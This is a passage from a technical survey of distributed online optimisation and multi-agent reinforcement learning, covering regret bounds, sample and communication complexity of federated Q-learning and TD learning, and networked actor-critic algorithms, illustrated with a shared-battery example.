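A distributed problem can remain tractable when its data change over time. In distributed online optimisation, the costs change from round to round, but not in response to the agents. *Multi-agent Online Optimization* (Yuan, Proutiere and Shi, 2024) describes the usual set-up. In each round, every agent chooses a decision and only then learns its cost function for that round. An adversary may pick the functions, so the agents cannot expect to choose the minimum each time and instead try to keep their regret low. An agent's regret is the total cost of its decisions, summed over all agents' cost functions and all rounds, minus the same total for the best fixed decision in hindsight.

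For convex costs, Wan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal and Efficient Algorithms for Decentralized Online Convex Optimization*, gave an algorithm whose regret after T rounds is, up to logarithms, of order

N·√T/g^(1/4).

They also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in N. The average regret per round tends to zero, as it would for a single computer. With 30 agents and a gap of 0.0037, the factor in front of N√T is about 4, compared with about 38 in earlier results, ignoring constants. The improvement comes from accelerated averaging, which needs several rounds of messages for each update. Because agents may send only one message per round, each agent keeps the same decision for a block of rounds and spreads the messages over the block.

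*Optimal Regret for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Online Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the result to compressed messages. Accelerated averaging amplifies compression errors, so before each averaging step the agents several times compress and send the part of the message that is still missing. The regret's dependence on T and g stays the same. If the squared compression error is at most 1 − ω times the message's squared length, the regret grows by a factor of 1/√ω, which is also unavoidable.

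Wan and colleagues note that any such online algorithm can be turned into one for fixed costs, but not the other way round, so the online problem is at least as hard as the one-stage problem. It is harder still if the agents must track a moving minimum instead of matching the best fixed decision. According to *Distributed Online Optimization in Dynamic Environments Using Mirror Descent* (2016), bringing the average regret to zero can then be impossible in the worst case. Useful bounds depend on how the minimum moves. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Improved Dynamic Regret* (Zhang, Ravier and colleagues, 2019) uses gradient tracking to obtain a bound that depends on the total change in the gradients at the successive minima, and not explicitly on the number of rounds.

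None of this carries over directly to the battery, because regret compares decisions under the costs that actually occurred. If both agents always draw, their regret is zero, since no fixed decision would have earned more with the battery charged at the same steps. Yet they earn 0.667 per step, while p = 1 and q = 0 would have earned 1 by keeping the battery charged all the time. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes a different measure, policy regret, which also counts how the costs would have changed under other decisions. In the battery example it is one third per step. For a learner that sees only the cost of the decision it has just made, the paper shows that no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret goes to zero if the costs can depend on the whole past, but some algorithms can if the costs depend only on a bounded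 number of past decisions. An MDP is between these two cases, since an action may have effects for an unlimited time, but in many systems the effects fade.

In a milder kind of reaction, the data depend on the current decision but not on a state left by earlier decisions. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (2022) studies agents that look for a common decision while each agent's decision shifts the distribution of its own data. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition, in terms of how strongly the data react, for exactly one stable solution to exist. A decision is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, even if it is not the best overall. Always drawing is stable in this sense for the battery agents, because drawing whenever possible is the right decision if the battery is charged a third of the time regardless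 of what the agent does.

### Dynamics that the agents know

If the agents know how their actions change the state, they can turn the sequential problem back into a one-stage problem. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the system to plan the best sequence of actions over a limited number of steps. It carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributed MPC as a Function Approximator*, describe a distributed version, in which agent i predicts its next state as

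s_i(t+1) = A_i·s_i(t) + B_i·a_i(t) + Σ_j A_ij·s_j(t) + b_i.

The matrices A_i and B_i describe how the agent's own state and action affect its next state, each A_ij describes the influence of a neighbour j, and b_i is a constant. These equations become constraints on the plan. If the costs and other constraints are convex, finding the plan is a convex problem whose unknowns are all the agents' paths over the coming steps.

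The agents solve it with the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. Each agent keeps copies of its neighbours' planned paths. In every round, it finds the best plan for itself and these copies, with a penalty for departing from the values last agreed. The agents then average all the copies of each path and adjust the multipliers that enforce agreement. The plans converge to the optimal joint plan, although agents communicate only with neighbours. The messages are longer than in a one-stage problem. If a state has two components and the plan covers 24 steps, one path has 50 numbers, including the starting state. The agents must also solve a new problem at every step.

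The guarantee applies to the plan, whose quality depends on the model and the number of steps it covers. Convergence also holds only in the limit, but a real controller has to act after a finite number of rounds. The guarantee does not apply to the shared battery, because the effect of two simultaneous draws is not linear. Two agents who knew the battery's rule could still easily find the best policy by comparing a few cases.

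Mallick and colleagues also let the agents learn the model from experience. They show that each agent can compute its part of a central Q-learning update from its own data and its neighbours' messages. Together, these parts make up the update of a single learner, so no agent has a learning target that shifts because of the others. This works for linear systems with convex costs, and they describe non-stationarity in general as an open challenge.

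### Dynamics that the agents must learn

Agents without a model have to learn from states in the order they occur, and successive states resemble each other. If the street cable is hot now, it will still be hot a minute later. An agent therefore learns less about the cable from sixty readings on one hot afternoon than from sixty readings on random days, and its errors over that afternoon do not average to zero. This breaks the assumption that made noisy gradients manageable in the one-stage problem.

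If the agents keep their policies fixed, the sequence of states is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters any more. Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Performance of Distributed Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used the fact that samples τ steps apart are nearly independent to analyse agents that estimate the value function of fixed policies together. In each step, every agent averages its estimate with its neighbours' and corrects it with its own latest reward. With a constant step size α, most of the initial error disappears geometrically, but only after the first τ steps. An error remains whose size is roughly

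α·τ + α²/g²,

leaving out constants that depend on the rewards, the features and the discount factor. With α = 0.001, τ = 20 and g = 0.1, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.0001, so the slow mixing of the system matters much more here than the slow mixing of the network. With a shrinking step size, the squared error goes to zero at a rate of about 1/k after k steps, up to logarithms. Romberg (2020), in *Decentralized Stochastic Approximation, Optimization, and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar result for a wider class of equations that agents can solve from Markov data.

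Learning depends on how quickly messages mix in the network and how quickly states mix in the system. Algorithm designers can speed up the mixing of messages with better weights, extra rounds of messages or acceleration, but sending more messages does not make the states mix faster. For example, a battery takes the same time to recharge however many messages its users send.

How quickly the system mixes also depends on the policies. The transition matrix of the shared battery has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and two with absolute value √(pq), so the influence of the starting state is multiplied by about √(pq) in every step. It falls to a tenth after about 4 steps if p and q are both 0.5, 22 steps if they are 0.9, and 230 steps if they are 0.99. As the agents learn to draw more often, the system therefore mixes more slowly and takes longer to learn about.

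When the policies change too, the agents have to cope with correlated samples and shifting data at the same time. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues analysed this case for agents whose states influence their neighbours' states. Each agent has a critic, which estimates its Q-function with step size β, and an actor, which changes its policy with step size α. After T steps, the average squared gradient of J is at most of the order of

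1/(αT) + 1/(βT) + α + β + α²/β²,

up to logarithms, plus two terms that more data cannot reduce, which come from simplifying the Q-function. The term α²/β² is the price of the shifting data. Each change of policy makes the critics' estimates out of date, so the critics must learn faster than the policies change. But a large β makes the estimates noisy, and a small α makes progress slow.

The bound shrinks fastest, like T^(−2/5), when α shrinks like T^(−3/5) and β like T^(−2/5). Reducing the bound tenfold then takes about 316 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many for noisy, nonconvex one-stage problems, where the rate is 1/√T. The T^(−2/5) rate is an upper bound, and a better algorithm or proof might improve it.

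The result also requires a single upper bound on the mixing time that holds for every policy the agents might try. The battery has no such bound unless something keeps p and q away from 1, because √(pq) can otherwise be arbitrarily close to 1. In consensus optimisation, the corresponding assumption concerns only the network, and one can check it before the agents start.

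## What a long horizon costs in samples and communication

The two agents that share a battery have so far maximised their average reward per step. Suppose they instead discount future rewards by γ, and the battery starts charged. If both agents always draw, they earn 2 now and are in the same position three steps later, so their return is V = 2 + γ³V = 2/(1−γ³). If only one ever draws, the battery stays charged and the return is 1/(1−γ).

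| γ | Effective horizon | Return if both always draw | Return if one always draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 0.618 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.38 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67.3 | 100 |

The best choice switches at a γ of about 0.618, where 1 + γ + γ² = 2. An algorithm for one-stage problems maximises the next reward, so it makes both agents draw regardless of γ. This is optimal for agents that look fewer than 2.6 steps ahead, but it loses about a quarter of the return at γ = 0.9 and about a third at γ = 0.99. Solving the one-stage problem more precisely would not help, because drawing is already its exact solution.

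The table compares policies that the agents follow forever. The values of single actions differ much less. If the agents follow the best policy from the next step on, drawing together once has a value of 9.29 at γ = 0.9, compared with 10 if only one agent draws. At γ = 0.99, the two values are 99.03 and 100. Drawing together lowers the value by less than 1 in both cases, but at γ = 0.99 a learner has to detect that difference between values ten times as large.

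### Learning from one's own estimates

The pair of equations for the home battery was an example of the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman. It states that the value of a state under a policy is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. There is a similar equation for the Q-function of the best policy, Q*:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)],

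where r(s, a) is the expected reward and s′ is the next state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, derive the property that makes the equation useful. If one inserts two different guesses into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can therefore start from an arbitrary guess and insert it again and again. For the home battery under the buy-and-sell policy, initial guesses of zero for "full" and "empty" become 2 and −1, then 1.1 and 0.8, then 2.72 and −0.01. They approach the true values of 5.79 and 4.21, and the largest error shrinks by a tenth each time. Cutting it to a tenth of its original size takes 22 repetitions at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99, however many states there are.

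Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does something similar with samples. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the learner changes its estimate V(s) by

η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)],

where η is the learning rate. TD learning evaluates a fixed policy. Q-learning looks for the best one and uses r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) as its target instead. In both methods, the target contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, which may be badly wrong at first. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

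The TD update resembles a gradient step that reduces the squared distance between V(s) and a target, but the target moves whenever the estimates change. Suppose both agents always draw from the shared battery, so that two empty steps follow each charged one. The average update for "charged" depends on the estimate for the first empty step, but the update for the first empty step does not depend on the estimate for "charged". If the updates were the gradient of some fixed cost function, these two effects would be equal, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The updates are therefore not the gradient of any such function. TD learning still converges here because of the factor γ, but the proofs for consensus optimisation do not apply.

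The squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation would be a fixed objective for a fixed policy. But to estimate its gradient without bias, a learner needs two independent next states from the same state and action, and a real battery produces only one.

### The price in samples

We can separate the burden of a long horizon from that of interaction in the simplest of the four settings, where every agent has its own copy of the same MDP. Most of the theory also assumes that each agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action.

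Let there be S states and A actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues proved in 2013 that, up to logarithms, any algorithm needs a total of at least the order of

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples to find Q* to within ε. Chen and colleagues give a newer proof, which begins with a tiny example. State 1 pays 1 per step. From there the system stays put with probability p, or moves to state 2, which pays nothing and which the system never leaves. The value of state 1 is 1/(1−γp).

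The hard case is when the probability of leaving, 1−p, is about as small as 1−γ. A small change in p then changes the value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much, so to estimate the value to within ε, a learner must know p to within about (1−γ)²ε. Each observation of whether the system leaves has a variance of about 1−γ. The number of observations needed is this variance divided by the square of the allowed error in p, which gives (1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

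With Chen and colleagues' choice of p, the system leaves state 1 about once in 27 steps at γ = 0.9 and once in 297 steps at γ = 0.99. Reducing the standard error of the estimated value to 0.1 takes about 9,100 observations at γ = 0.9 and 10.4 million at γ = 0.99. The example involves no choice of actions, so the bound applies to policy evaluation too. The nearest counterpart of the horizon in consensus optimisation is the condition number κ, and with exact gradients the number of iterations the best algorithms need grows only as the square root of κ.

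An algorithm can attain the bound by estimating the transition probabilities and then planning as if the estimates were correct. TD learning also attains it, but plain Q-learning does not if there are two or more actions. For that case, Chen and colleagues report matching upper and lower bounds of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per state-action pair, which is larger by a factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

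The usual explanation is that Q-learning overestimates. Suppose two actions are equally good and the learner's estimates of them have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The larger estimate is on average 0.56σ too high. Q-learning uses it in the next target, and the error spreads to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds b to every target, the estimates end up too high by b/(1−γ), which is 10b at γ = 0.9 and 100b at γ = 0.99.

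If N agents pool their samples, each needs to draw at best 1/N of the total. To achieve this, however, they have to communicate.

### The price in communication

Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, asked how often the agents must communicate to benefit from one another's samples at all. In the algorithms they consider, each agent runs Q-learning on its own samples, and in certain rounds a server replaces all the agents' Q-functions with their average. Suppose each agent draws n samples per state-action pair. If there are fewer rounds than the order of

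1/((1−γ)·log²n),

then for some MDP the expected error is at least of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, however many agents take part. A single agent working alone already achieves this rate in n. The result covers every timetable for the rounds and every batch size, provided that γ is at least 5/6 and the learning rate is either constant or shrinks roughly like 1/t.

The rounds are necessary because of the overestimation. Suppose 100 agents each estimate the values of the two equally good actions with error σ. If each agent picks its larger estimate and the server averages the results, the average is still 0.56σ too high, since all the agents err in the same direction. If the server averages the estimates for each action first, their error falls to σ/10, and the larger average is only 0.056σ too high. Averaging must therefore come before taking the maximum. Between rounds, each agent takes maxima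 over its own noisy estimates, so the bias that builds up is the same with 100 agents as with two.

Salgia and Chi also give an algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, that attains both the sample bound and the communication bound up to logarithms. It runs in epochs, each of which halves the error. At the start of an epoch, the agents use many samples to estimate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at their current Q-function, the reference. In each update that follows, every agent estimates only how the right-hand side differs between the latest Q-function and the reference, using the same samples for both so that most of the noise cancels. Each update uses a large batch of samples and the server averages after every one, so the agents make a few accurate updates instead of many noisy ones between rounds.

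The table gives the number of samples and communication rounds needed for an accuracy of ε = 0.1. The last row is calculated from the algorithm's prescribed settings with a learning rate of one half. The other counts ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per state-action pair, best possible | 100,000 | 100 million |
| The same, for each of 100 agents | 1,000 | 1 million |
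| Samples per state-action pair, one agent with plain Q-learning | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Communication rounds, lower bound | 10 | 100 |
| Communication rounds in Fed-DVR-Q | 287 | 4,411 |

The lower bound has an unspecified constant and a squared logarithm in the denominator, so it reliably shows how the number of rounds grows with the horizon, but not the number itself. For a fixed γ, the number of rounds Fed-DVR-Q uses grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, which is consistent with the nearly constant number of rounds in Maity and Mitra's robust algorithm.

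Simpler methods have weaker guarantees. FedSynQ, an earlier algorithm in which the agents make ordinary small updates between rounds, has a guarantee of order 1/(N(1−γ)⁵ε²) samples per agent and state-action pair. Chen and colleagues note that this improves on a single agent's guarantee only if N is larger than about 1/(1−γ), which is roughly a hundred agents at γ = 0.99.

The bound applies only to agents that exchange Q-functions. If each agent sent its observed transition frequencies instead, the server could pool them and plan after a single round, using the samples as efficiently as possible. The messages would be longer, because a table of transition frequencies has up to S²A entries, while a Q-function has SA. With 100,000 states and 10 actions, each agent would send up to 100 billion numbers, compared with about 4.4 billion over 4,411 rounds of Q-functions. For a system as small as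 the shared battery, the single exchange would require far less communication.

Agents that use features instead of tables face a similar problem. In *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation and Logarithmic Communication*, the number of synchronisations grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, but each synchronisation works backwards through all H steps of an episode. The server updates the value estimate for the last step and broadcasts it. The agents need this estimate to compute the targets for the step before, so they cannot send the data for all steps at once. If an episode has 24 hourly decisions, each synchronisation requires 24 exchanges, one after another.

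When agents maximise the average reward, there is no discount factor to set the horizon. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the span of the bias function, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under the best policy. For the shared battery the span is 2, since starting just after it has run empty loses two steps of reward. The paper's federated algorithm needs about span/ε rounds to find the average reward to within ε, however many agents there are. For the battery, an ε of 0.01 would require about 200 rounds, even though the battery never takes more than two steps to recover. This is because the algorithm approximates the average with discounted returns, and an accurate approximation requires a γ close to 1.

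All these agents have identical copies of the MDP. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) shows that if the copies differ, as with batteries of different ages, long gaps between rounds slow convergence even in long runs. With E updates between rounds, where E is at least 2, the error after T updates cannot shrink faster than about E/((1−γ)T) for a wide range of step sizes. Agents that average after every tenth update will therefore eventually need about ten times as many samples to reach the same error as agents that average after every update.

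### Averaging only once

Policy evaluation needs far less communication. In *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2023), N agents run TD learning on separate copies of an MDP, representing the value function as a weighted sum of features. They communicate only at the end, to average their weights once. After enough steps, the squared error is about 1/N of a single agent's. Without a server, the agents can compute the final average by communicating with their neighbours, in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the number of learning steps.

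Liu and Olshevsky assumed independent samples. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2024), in *One-Shot Averaging for Distributed TD(λ) Under Markov Sampling*, proved the same speed-up for agents that learn from states in the order they occur, and for a wider family of TD methods. They split the expected squared error of the averaged estimate into two parts. The first is the mean of the agents' own squared errors, divided by N. The second depends only on how far each agent's expected estimate is from the solution. After T steps, the first part is of order 1/(NT) and the second is at most of order 1/T², up to logarithms, so for large T only the first part matters.

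The second part shrinks so quickly because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is linear. It contains no maximum, so noise in an agent's estimates does not turn into bias, and the agents can average early or late with the same result. Salgia and Chi give this as the reason their bound does not contradict these results.

Learning still takes more time when the horizon is longer. In Liu and Olshevsky's bound for a shrinking step size, the initial error starts to fade only after about 16/((1−γ)²ω) steps, where ω measures how well the features distinguish the states. Since ω is at most 1, that is at least 1,600 steps at γ = 0.9 and 160,000 at γ = 0.99.

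Linearity also helps when agents share one system but have private rewards. In the first version of the same paper, Liu and Olshevsky (2022) have each agent estimate the value function for its own reward while all policies stay fixed. The average of these value functions is the value function for the average reward, so the agents again need to average only once, at the end. The method matches the known convergence rate of ordinary TD learning however many agents there are. But in general it brings no speed-up, because all the agents observe the same transitions. For example, if only the first agent's actions and rewards mattered, the other agents would provide no useful information.

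In these results, a longer horizon requires more samples in both tasks, but more communication only when the agents are improving the policy. The agents could try to avoid this extra communication by evaluating a policy, averaging once, improving the policy and repeating. This procedure, known as policy iteration, is guaranteed in general to shrink the error by a factor of γ with each improvement. It may therefore still need a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1−γ), although many problems need far fewer.

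### The same prices in other units

These figures arguably exaggerate the difficulty of long horizons. They are based on rewards of up to 1 and a permitted error of 0.1. The return can reach 1/(1−γ), so this error is 1 per cent of the largest possible return at γ = 0.9 but 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.99. If the permitted error is instead a fixed fraction δ of the largest return, ε equals δ/(1−γ), and the number of samples per state-action pair becomes 1/((1−γ)δ²). For δ = 1 per cent, that is 100,000 at γ = 0.9 and 1 million at γ = 0.99, a tenfold increase instead of a thousandfold one. Counting episodes instead of steps removes the remaining factor, since an episode as long as the effective horizon contains 1/(1−γ) steps.

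This calculation is rough, but there are theorems to the same effect. Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade (2020), in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, proved that when the total reward per episode is at most 1, the number of episodes an agent needs grows only logarithmically with episode length. This refuted a published conjecture. Zhang, Ji and Du (2021), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, gave an efficient algorithm that needs about SA/ε² episodes for small ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is essentially the number needed when each episode has only one decision.

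Both results assume a finite number of states and actions, and transition probabilities that are the same at every step of the episode. If the probabilities differed from step to step, a longer episode would have more of them to learn. In both results, an episode also counts as one unit whatever its length, although a hundred-hour episode takes a hundred times as long to run on a battery as a one-hour episode.

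The right scaling depends on the question. An operator who wants to be within 1 per cent of the best annual profit can use relative error. The shared battery is easy by that standard, because always drawing together earns 67 and the best policy earns 100. A learner that compares single actions, as Q-learning does, has to distinguish 99.03 from 100, so the absolute error matters.

Rescaling the rewards does not reduce the communication needed. Dividing them all by 100 shrinks the values and their errors by the same factor and leaves Salgia and Chi's minimum number of rounds unchanged.

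### Small gradients and long chains of estimates

A long horizon can also make the gradient very small in policy gradient methods. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses the right one of two actions k times in a row, and it chooses the right one with probability θ each time. Its expected reward is θ^k and the gradient is k·θ^(k−1). At θ = 0.5, the gradient is about 0.02 for k = 10 and about 9·10⁻¹⁴ for k = 50. Five agents that must all choose correctly ten times are no better off, since they have the same chance of success as one agent with k = 50.

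Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan (2021), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a general version. They describe a chain of states on which the gradient and many of its higher derivatives are exponentially small in the horizon for a large set of poor policies. An agent with such a policy seems to have reached a stationary point, and it would need an enormous number of samples to estimate the gradient's direction. By contrast, for a smooth and strongly convex one-stage cost, a tiny gradient proves that the agent is close to the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues obtain better guarantees when the agent starts from a wide range of states, but a physical system can rarely be restarted at will.

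Experiments also suggest that long horizons are hard in practice. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on recorded datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many standard algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance, however much data they had. Methods that shorten the horizon did much better. One such method adds up the rewards of several steps before it bootstraps. With ten steps per target, γ = 0.99 acts like 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the effective horizon in updates falls from 100 to about 10. However, the target then reflects the ten recorded actions, which may not be the best ones.

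## Algorithms that average value estimates

Averaging suits the team's value function, although it worked badly for the shared battery's policies. The value function is the same for every agent, so the mean of several estimates of it is also an estimate of it. Most algorithms for the networked multi-agent MDP therefore average the agents' value estimates but let each agent keep its own policy.

### A Q-table at every node

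*QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) presents an early algorithm of this kind. In one of its examples, the agents are temperature sensors in different places in a building with a single thermostatic controller. The agents do not act. A remote controller chooses the action, and every agent observes the state and the action. Agent i also observes a private cost c_i, such as the squared gap between its temperature and the desired one. The aim is to minimise the average of these costs, discounted over time.

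Each agent keeps a complete table of Q-values. After the controller has taken action a in state s and the system has moved to s′, agent i changes one entry:

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) − β·Σ_j [Q_i(s, a) − Q_j(s, a)] + α·[c_i + γ·min over a′ of Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the agent's neighbours. The term with β pulls the entry towards the neighbours' entries. The term with α is the ordinary Q-learning update, with a minimum in place of the maximum because these are costs.

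An example with two rooms shows why the agents have to average while they learn. Suppose the controller can heat both rooms a little now, at a discomfort cost of 1 in each, or wait. If it waits, it can later heat only one room, which then has no cost, while the other has a cost of 4. With γ = 0.9, waiting has an average discounted cost of 0.9·2 = 1.8 per room, so heating now is better. If each sensor learned only from its own costs, it would give waiting a value of 0, because the best later action for its own room has no cost. One-shot averaging of the finished tables would then give 0 for waiting and 1 for heating now, and the controller would wait. One-shot averaging works for fixed policies but fails here because each sensor has already taken the minimum over its own later costs. In QD-learning, the sensors' entries for the two later actions approach the average cost of 2 before the minimum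 is taken, so waiting gets its correct value of 1.8.

Both step sizes shrink as visits to a state-action pair increase, but β shrinks more slowly. In the paper's simulation, after 1,000 visits α has fallen to a thousandth of its initial value and β to a quarter. Agreement therefore becomes much faster than learning, and in the long run every agent updates almost as if it observed the average cost.

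Kar and colleagues proved that every agent's table converges with probability one to the Q-function of the best policy, provided each state-action pair keeps occurring. Links may fail at random, and the network may even be disconnected at every moment, as long as it is connected on average. The guarantee is for the global optimum because one controller chooses the whole action, and because Q-learning can learn about the best policy from data that other policies produce. The target therefore stays fixed while the agents learn. But the theorem gives no convergence rate, and twenty batteries would need a table with about a trillion entries. Kar and colleagues left agents that choose their own actions and agents that do not see the whole state to future work.

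### Evaluating fixed policies

To avoid large tables, agents can represent the value of a state as a weighted sum of features, V(s) = φ(s)·v, where φ(s) is a short list of numbers describing the state and v is a vector of weights. In the distributed TD learning that Doan, Maguluri and Romberg analysed, agent i updates its copy of the weights by

v_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij·v_j(k) + α·δ_i(k)·φ(s_k),

δ_i(k) = r_i + γ·φ(s_{k+1})·v_i(k) − φ(s_k)·v_i(k).

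Each agent i computes the TD error δ_i from its own reward r_i. The update has the same form as the distributed subgradient method, with δ_i·φ in place of the negative subgradient.

Suppose both agents always draw from the shared battery, a unit is worth 1 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2, and γ is 0.9. Using only its own rewards, agent 1 would value a charged battery at 3.69 and agent 2 at 18.45. The value for the average reward is 11.07. If both agents already hold the correct average values, their TD errors in the charged state are −2 and +2, because one reward is 2 below the average and the other is 2 above it. The errors sum to zero, as the gradients 5, 2 and −7 did for the three agents in a line. As in that example, they keep the agents' estimates slightly apart when the step size is constant.

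While the policies are fixed, the average update for agent i is α·(b_i − A·v_i), apart from the mixing, with

A = E[φ(s)·(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] and b_i = E[r_i·φ(s)].

The matrix A is the same for every agent, and only b_i is private. The agents seek the v at which A·v equals the average of the b_i. If A were symmetric, A·v − b_i would be the gradient of the quadratic cost ½vᵀAv − b_iᵀv, and the problem would be consensus optimisation. In general A is not symmetric, so A·v − b_i is not the gradient of any cost.

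The difference is small, however. If the features are linearly independent and the states come from the policies under evaluation, vᵀAv is positive for every nonzero v. An average step with a small step size then brings the estimate closer to the solution, much as a gradient step does for a strongly convex cost. The other properties behind the consensus guarantees also hold, except that successive samples are correlated. All agents look for the same v, each can compute its own update, and changing v does not affect the battery.

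In 2018, Wai and colleagues turned the task into a true optimisation problem. The solution also minimises the sum over agents of ½(A·v − b_i)ᵀC⁻¹(A·v − b_i), where C = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]. This is a convex consensus problem, but single samples again give a biased gradient, because it contains products of expected values. Wai and colleagues removed the products by giving each agent an auxiliary vector u_i:

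min over v, max over u_1, …, u_N of Σ_i [u_iᵀ(A·v − b_i) − ½u_iᵀC·u_i].

The agents solve a saddle-point problem in which they agree on v while each keeps its own u_i. The method combines gradient tracking across the network with a running average over the samples, and it converges geometrically on a fixed set of recorded transitions.

Recorded data can also help to find better policies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues analysed one method, decentralised fitted Q-iteration, in a second paper of 2018. For each recorded step, every agent computes a target equal to its own reward plus γ times the largest next Q-value under the current estimate. The agents then fit one function to all their targets by least squares, which is ordinary consensus optimisation, and use it to compute new targets. The data stay fixed during each fit, so the algorithms for one-stage problems apply directly. But the agents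 must solve a series of such problems, and a longer horizon makes the series longer. If they stop a fit before they fully agree, the disagreement enters the next targets, and the paper's error bound has an extra term for this.

### One round of the actor-critic

In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 actor-critic algorithm, the agents choose their own actions and improve their policies while the system runs. Agent i stores the parameters θ_i of its policy, the weights ω_i of its critic, and a running average m_i of its own reward. The critic estimates the team's Q-function as Q_i(s, a) = ω_i·φ(s, a), where a is the joint action. One round has five steps.

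1. The agent observes the new state s′ and its own reward r_i, and moves m_i slightly towards r_i.
2. It draws its next action from its policy and observes the actions of all the other agents. Together they form the joint action a′.
3. It computes the TD error δ_i = r_i − m_i + Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a) and the provisional weights ω̃_i = ω_i + β·δ_i·φ(s, a).
4. It computes the advantage A_i of its previous action from Q_i and, following the policy gradient theorem, changes its policy parameters by α·A_i·∇log π_i(a_i|s).
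5. It sends ω̃_i to its neighbours and sets ω_i to a weighted average of its own provisional weights and theirs.

The messages contain neither rewards nor policies. In the paper's first simulation, ω_i has ten components, so each agent sends ten numbers to each neighbour in each round, even though the 20 agents have about a million joint actions.

The critic needs every agent's action as input. For the shared battery with p = q = 0.5, the true advantage of drawing is −0.17 when the other agent also draws and 0.5 when it does not. A critic that received only its own agent's action would give the same estimate in both cases.

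A second algorithm in the same paper estimates the value of states instead of the Q-function. With a single agent, the TD error of such a critic can serve as an estimate of the advantage. With several agents, δ_i contains only agent i's reward, so using it this way would teach the agent to maximise its private gain. Each agent therefore also learns a model of the team's average reward, by minimising the squared differences between the model and all the agents' rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that this subproblem has the separable form of distributed optimisation. In the simulation, an agent sends 16 numbers per round: ten weights for the reward model, five for the value function, and its running average. The agents must still see one another's actions, which are an input to the reward model.

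### Policies that move the target

When the policies change, A and b_i change with them, and so does the critics' solution. Zhang and colleagues handle this with two time scales, letting the policies' step size α shrink faster than the critics' step size β. In their simulation, α is t^(−0.85) and β is t^(−0.65) at step t, so α/β falls to 0.40 after a hundred steps and 0.06 after a million. The policies thus become nearly fixed relative to the critics, and the argument for fixed policies applies again.

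Until the critics agree, their errors affect the policies. Suppose agent 2 draws from the shared battery with probability 0.9. Agent 1 should draw less, because the gradient of J with respect to p has the sign of 1 − 2·0.9² = −0.62. But if agent 1's critic so far includes only half of agent 2's reward, the estimated gradient has the sign of 1 − 0.9² = +0.19, and agent 1 draws more. The battery is then empty more often, and both agents collect their next data under the worse policy.

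In consensus optimisation, averaging moves a poor copy of x closer to the other copies. The agents here do not average their policies, so a poor policy gets no such correction. Agent 1 corrects a mistake in its policy only after its critic has improved and it has taken further policy steps.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for fixed policies, all the critics converge with probability one to the same weights. When the agents also update their policies, each agent's policy parameters converge with probability one to a point where the average update is zero. This point is a stationary point of J if the features can represent the Q-function exactly. Otherwise, it is close to a stationary point if the approximation error is small. In either case, the agents may not reach the best joint policy.

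The proof assumes the conditions of the policy gradient theorem, linear function approximation, and policy parameters that stay within a bounded set. Every agent must see the global state and all actions, so only the rewards are private. The result does not cover neural networks, because even single-agent TD learning can diverge with non-linear function approximation.

The 2018 simulations are now mainly of historical interest. The first used 20 agents with two actions each in a randomly generated system with 20 states. In the second, ten agents moved to separate landmarks, using small neural networks as critics and policies. In both, the networked agents learned somewhat more slowly than a centralised learner but reached nearly the same returns. The paper shows these results only as curves.

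### Rates for moving policies

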